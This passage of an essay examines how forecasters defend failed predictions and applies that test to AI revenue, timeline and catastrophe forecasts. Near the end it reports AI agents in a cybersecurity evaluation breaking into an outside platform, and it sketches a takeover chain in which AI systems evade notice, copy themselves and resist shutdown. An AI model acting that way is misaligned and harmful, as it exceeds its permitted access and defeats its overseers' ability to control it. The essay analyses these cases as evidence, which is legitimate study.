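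Listeners are biased too. In another of Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum's experiments, 40 people saw a player's practice throws and where the player's dart had landed. They were more willing to say that the player "almost hit" the center if the practice throws had been bad. Even when the dart landed well away from the center, 15 of the 40 leaned toward "almost" for a poor player, compared with 5 for a good one. An earlier experiment found no such effect when people were only told in words how well the boy with the ball usually did, so the effect may depend on how vivid the expectations are. If the effect carries over to politics, a forecaster who predicts something outlandish will get too much credit when it comes anywhere near happening.

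The test is also of little use where there was no vote, no market and no archive likely to open. A forecaster may still be right that a government nearly fell or a treaty was nearly signed. But without evidence that a close miss was more likely under their theory than under the rival theory, confidence in their theory should drop as much as it would after any other miss, which in the earlier example means to 40 percent.

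## Applying the test to forecasts about AI

Forecasters have attached dates and numbers to many claims about AI, and enough of those dates have passed to apply the test. Few of the replies to failed forecasts are close-call defenses in the strict sense.

### A missed number

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. He also estimated that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue in mid-2026. He got that date by "very naively extrapolating" from recent growth, in which revenue doubled every six months.

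In March 2026, someone grading the essay shortened this to a prediction of $100 billion in AI revenue and called it Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that "being off by less than a factor of 2 doesn't seem that bad" and added that it wasn't even April yet. The grader agreed that the grade had been harsh.

This isn't a close-call defense, because the reader named nothing that could have gone differently. In the remark about a factor of two, the reader was asking for partial credit. The remark about April was correct, since the deadline hadn't arrived. Also, the reader made these remarks, not Aschenbrenner.

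Grading the forecast as originally written changes the result. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and that OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August, or about $105 billion together. Axios (2026) put the two companies at about $120 billion in late July. So the shortened forecast came true more or less on time. But the original forecast was about a single company, and Anthropic, the larger of the two, was well short of $100 billion. Even the $65 billion is generous, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

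Anthropic's revenue fell short of Aschenbrenner's forecast by a factor of about 1.5. If revenue doubles every six months, that is a delay of less than four months. To see whether the miss hurts his theory, suppose a rival theory in 2024 had predicted that revenue would double only once a year. Starting from $10 billion in early 2025, as Aschenbrenner did, the rival would have predicted about $28 billion by mid-2026, too low by a factor of 2.3. If both forecasts had a typical error of a factor of two in either direction, someone who started out equally confident in the two theories should now be about 63 percent confident in Aschenbrenner's. His theory gained support relative to the rival even though its forecast missed, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any claim about what nearly happened.

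Someone making a real close-call defense would need to say what would have had to be different for the forecast to come true. For example, they could say that Anthropic would have reached $100 billion by July if it had had enough chips to serve every customer. Records of the orders it turned away would then support or undermine that claim.

### A forecast that is not yet due

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a leading company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply. AI research then speeds up until superintelligence arrives later that year.

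Two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have changed their forecasts several times since. The table gives the dates by which each thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. The last row gives only the year in which they thought it likely.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
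| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change between August and November is larger than it looks because the milestones differ in difficulty. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is harder to reach. It requires AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team in the world working without AI.

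The authors' dates moved later during 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo attributing the change to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

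Then the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two main reasons. The length of the coding tasks that AIs could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than the forecasters had assumed, and a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

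The largest change came in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, such a speedup by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They wrote that the model had been wrong and looked for the reasons.

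The scenario's first big date is March 2027, so in December 2026 there is no failed forecast to defend. When the authors moved their dates back in 2025, they didn't say that superhuman coders had nearly arrived. They have moved their dates both earlier and later and said which evidence led them to do so, so they weren't simply using the off-on-timing defense either.

Their grading was also fairly strict. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent instead of 65, but they preferred the lower figure because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. Progress on coding tasks was slightly ahead of what their model had implied in April 2025, but only 66 percent as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. They reported both comparisons, and a reader judging the forecast as published would use the 66 percent figure.

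Resemblances between the scenario and the news are harder to grade. FutureSearch, whose forecasters worked on the original timelines, found the parallels unnerving. In the scenario, the government pushes "AI safety sympathizers" out of an AI project in 2027. In February 2026, the US defense secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the designation. The two events share a theme, but the real one would not satisfy the prediction. FutureSearch's writer admitted having no way to measure how close such details were, and moved the company's forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

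If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters can reply that they made the November forecast on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and that the assumption failed. This is the first defense on Tetlock's list, and it is stronger here because the assumption was in the forecast from the start. But somebody should define "substantial" now. Otherwise, a three-month delay at one company could excuse any result.

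### Forecasts that were too slow

Most recent forecasts about AI have had the opposite problem: they underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

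One-year forecasts did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI scored 40.7 percent. But forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

Todd attributes his mistaken AI forecasts to errors in his method, whereas a close-call defense would claim that progress nearly stayed slow. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but by September it had scored 94 percent. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.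 He corrected both errors and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

The superforecasters' scores come partly from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities superforecasters assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Superforecasters gave the outcomes of the other three questions 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. The institute's summary includes no explanation from the superforecasters, so it would be unfair to attribute a defense to them.

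Bad luck is a poor explanation for these results. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The questions weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. But even if they had been perfectly correlated, the chance by the superforecasters' estimates could not have been higher than 2.3 percent. A better explanation would be that both groups misjudged how fast language models were improving.

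Forecasters who predicted slow progress can use the close-call defense too. They could say that progress would have stayed slow if companies hadn't discovered how to train models to reason at length. To support this, they would have to show that the discovery was a lucky accident and that nobody else was likely to make it soon.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

Predictions of disaster are harder to test because they often omit the details needed to judge them. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote, in an online comment that soon disappeared, that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" with AI lay within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024, but he gave no probability and didn't describe the danger, so nobody can settle whether the forecast failed, let alone whether it nearly came true.

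A forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can also say that the warning prevented it. This is called a self-defeating forecast, and claiming one requires different evidence from claiming a close call. The forecaster has to show that people acted because of the warning and that the disaster would have happened if they hadn't. If the warning worked early, there might be no near miss to point to.

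The year 2000 computer problem shows how to examine such a claim. Experts warned that programs storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But Italy, which had prepared much less, also had few problems. This suggests some of the warnings were exaggerated, though Italians also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

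The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of AI risk during the project, and three of the six attributed this to new attention to the danger from policymakers and the public. These three changed their forecasts while the outcome was still open, so they have a stronger case than someone who mentions prevention only after the deadline.

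#### When an incident is a near miss

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether an incident like this is a near miss depends on the forecast. If someone had predicted that AI agents would break into an outside company, the prediction would have been correct. If the forecast was that AI would take over the world, we have to ask how many more things would have had to happen for it to come true.

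Suppose that after a break-in, AI agents would still have had to go unnoticed, copy themselves elsewhere, survive attempts to shut them down, obtain money and computers, and overcome any government response in order to take over. If each of these five steps had a 50 percent chance once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of takeover after the break-in was about 3 percent. That is an alarming chance for such a large catastrophe, but few people would say that a takeover almost happened.

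An incident can be evidence for a theory without being a near miss. The participants in the 2023 project tried to agree on such evidence beforehand. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of such abilities than to theoretical arguments. The worried group said they would be less worried if years passed without any such demonstrations.

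The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a numerical example of a good question. A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent names an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to about 3.4 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4 percent. Writing down both numbers prevents the skeptic from counting the event as evidence if it happens but ignoring its absence.

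#### What to write down in advance

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This forecast has a deadline, November 2029, which many warnings lack, but it still needs a probability.

Suppose a listener is equally confident in Christiano's view and in a rival view that the chance of takeover by then is 1 percent. If no takeover happens, the listener's confidence in Christiano's view should drop from 50 percent to 17 percent if "high" means 80 percent, but only to 41 percent if it means 30 percent. A 30 percent risk can be an excellent reason for drastic action, but three years without a takeover would be weak evidence against that estimate, so Christiano wouldn't need to claim a close call.

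The forecast also needs a definition of takeover that somebody can check in 2029. Such a definition is hard to write. The 2023 project's organizers, for example, defined one form of existential catastrophe as a world economy that stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That is precise, but nobody alive now could confirm that it had happened. A more practical definition might specify which governments or companies would have lost control of what, and for how long.

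Christiano could also say now which incidents would count as near misses. One candidate is an AI system that keeps running for a week on computers its developer doesn't control, despite attempts to shut it down. If that happens, he can fairly claim some support in 2029. If nothing like it happens, listeners should lower their confidence more than they would for the missed forecast alone.

Finally, he could give one probability for a world in which AI companies continue as they are and another for one in which governments force them to slow down. *AI 2027* should also include both probabilities, because it urges companies to pause while predicting what will happen if nobody does. If companies listen, the two probabilities will show how much the forecaster had expected a pause to change the risk.

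### How far people in the AI risk debate change their minds

In 2025, Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a study of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out who is right. Largely the same team had run the 2023 project, which the institute described in an earlier report.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent.

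The groups mostly disagreed about the long term. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. One of the best questions they found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Both groups could therefore see most of their short-term forecasts come true and keep their views without making excuses.

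Forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress can't settle the argument either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A superforecaster who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability should revise that estimate, but that error doesn't by itself show that the worried experts are right about extinction.

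Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed participants' views more. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave complicated answers. Few had abandoned their original theory.

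No published study seems to have measured how often people who make forecasts about AI use the close-call defense. Tetlock's findings about political experts may apply to them, but his experts were explaining failed forecasts, while most of the forecasts in the 2023 project had not yet resolved. Many of the questions from that project and the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. Researchers could then repeat Tetlock's 1998 interviews with these participants, whose original probabilities are on record.
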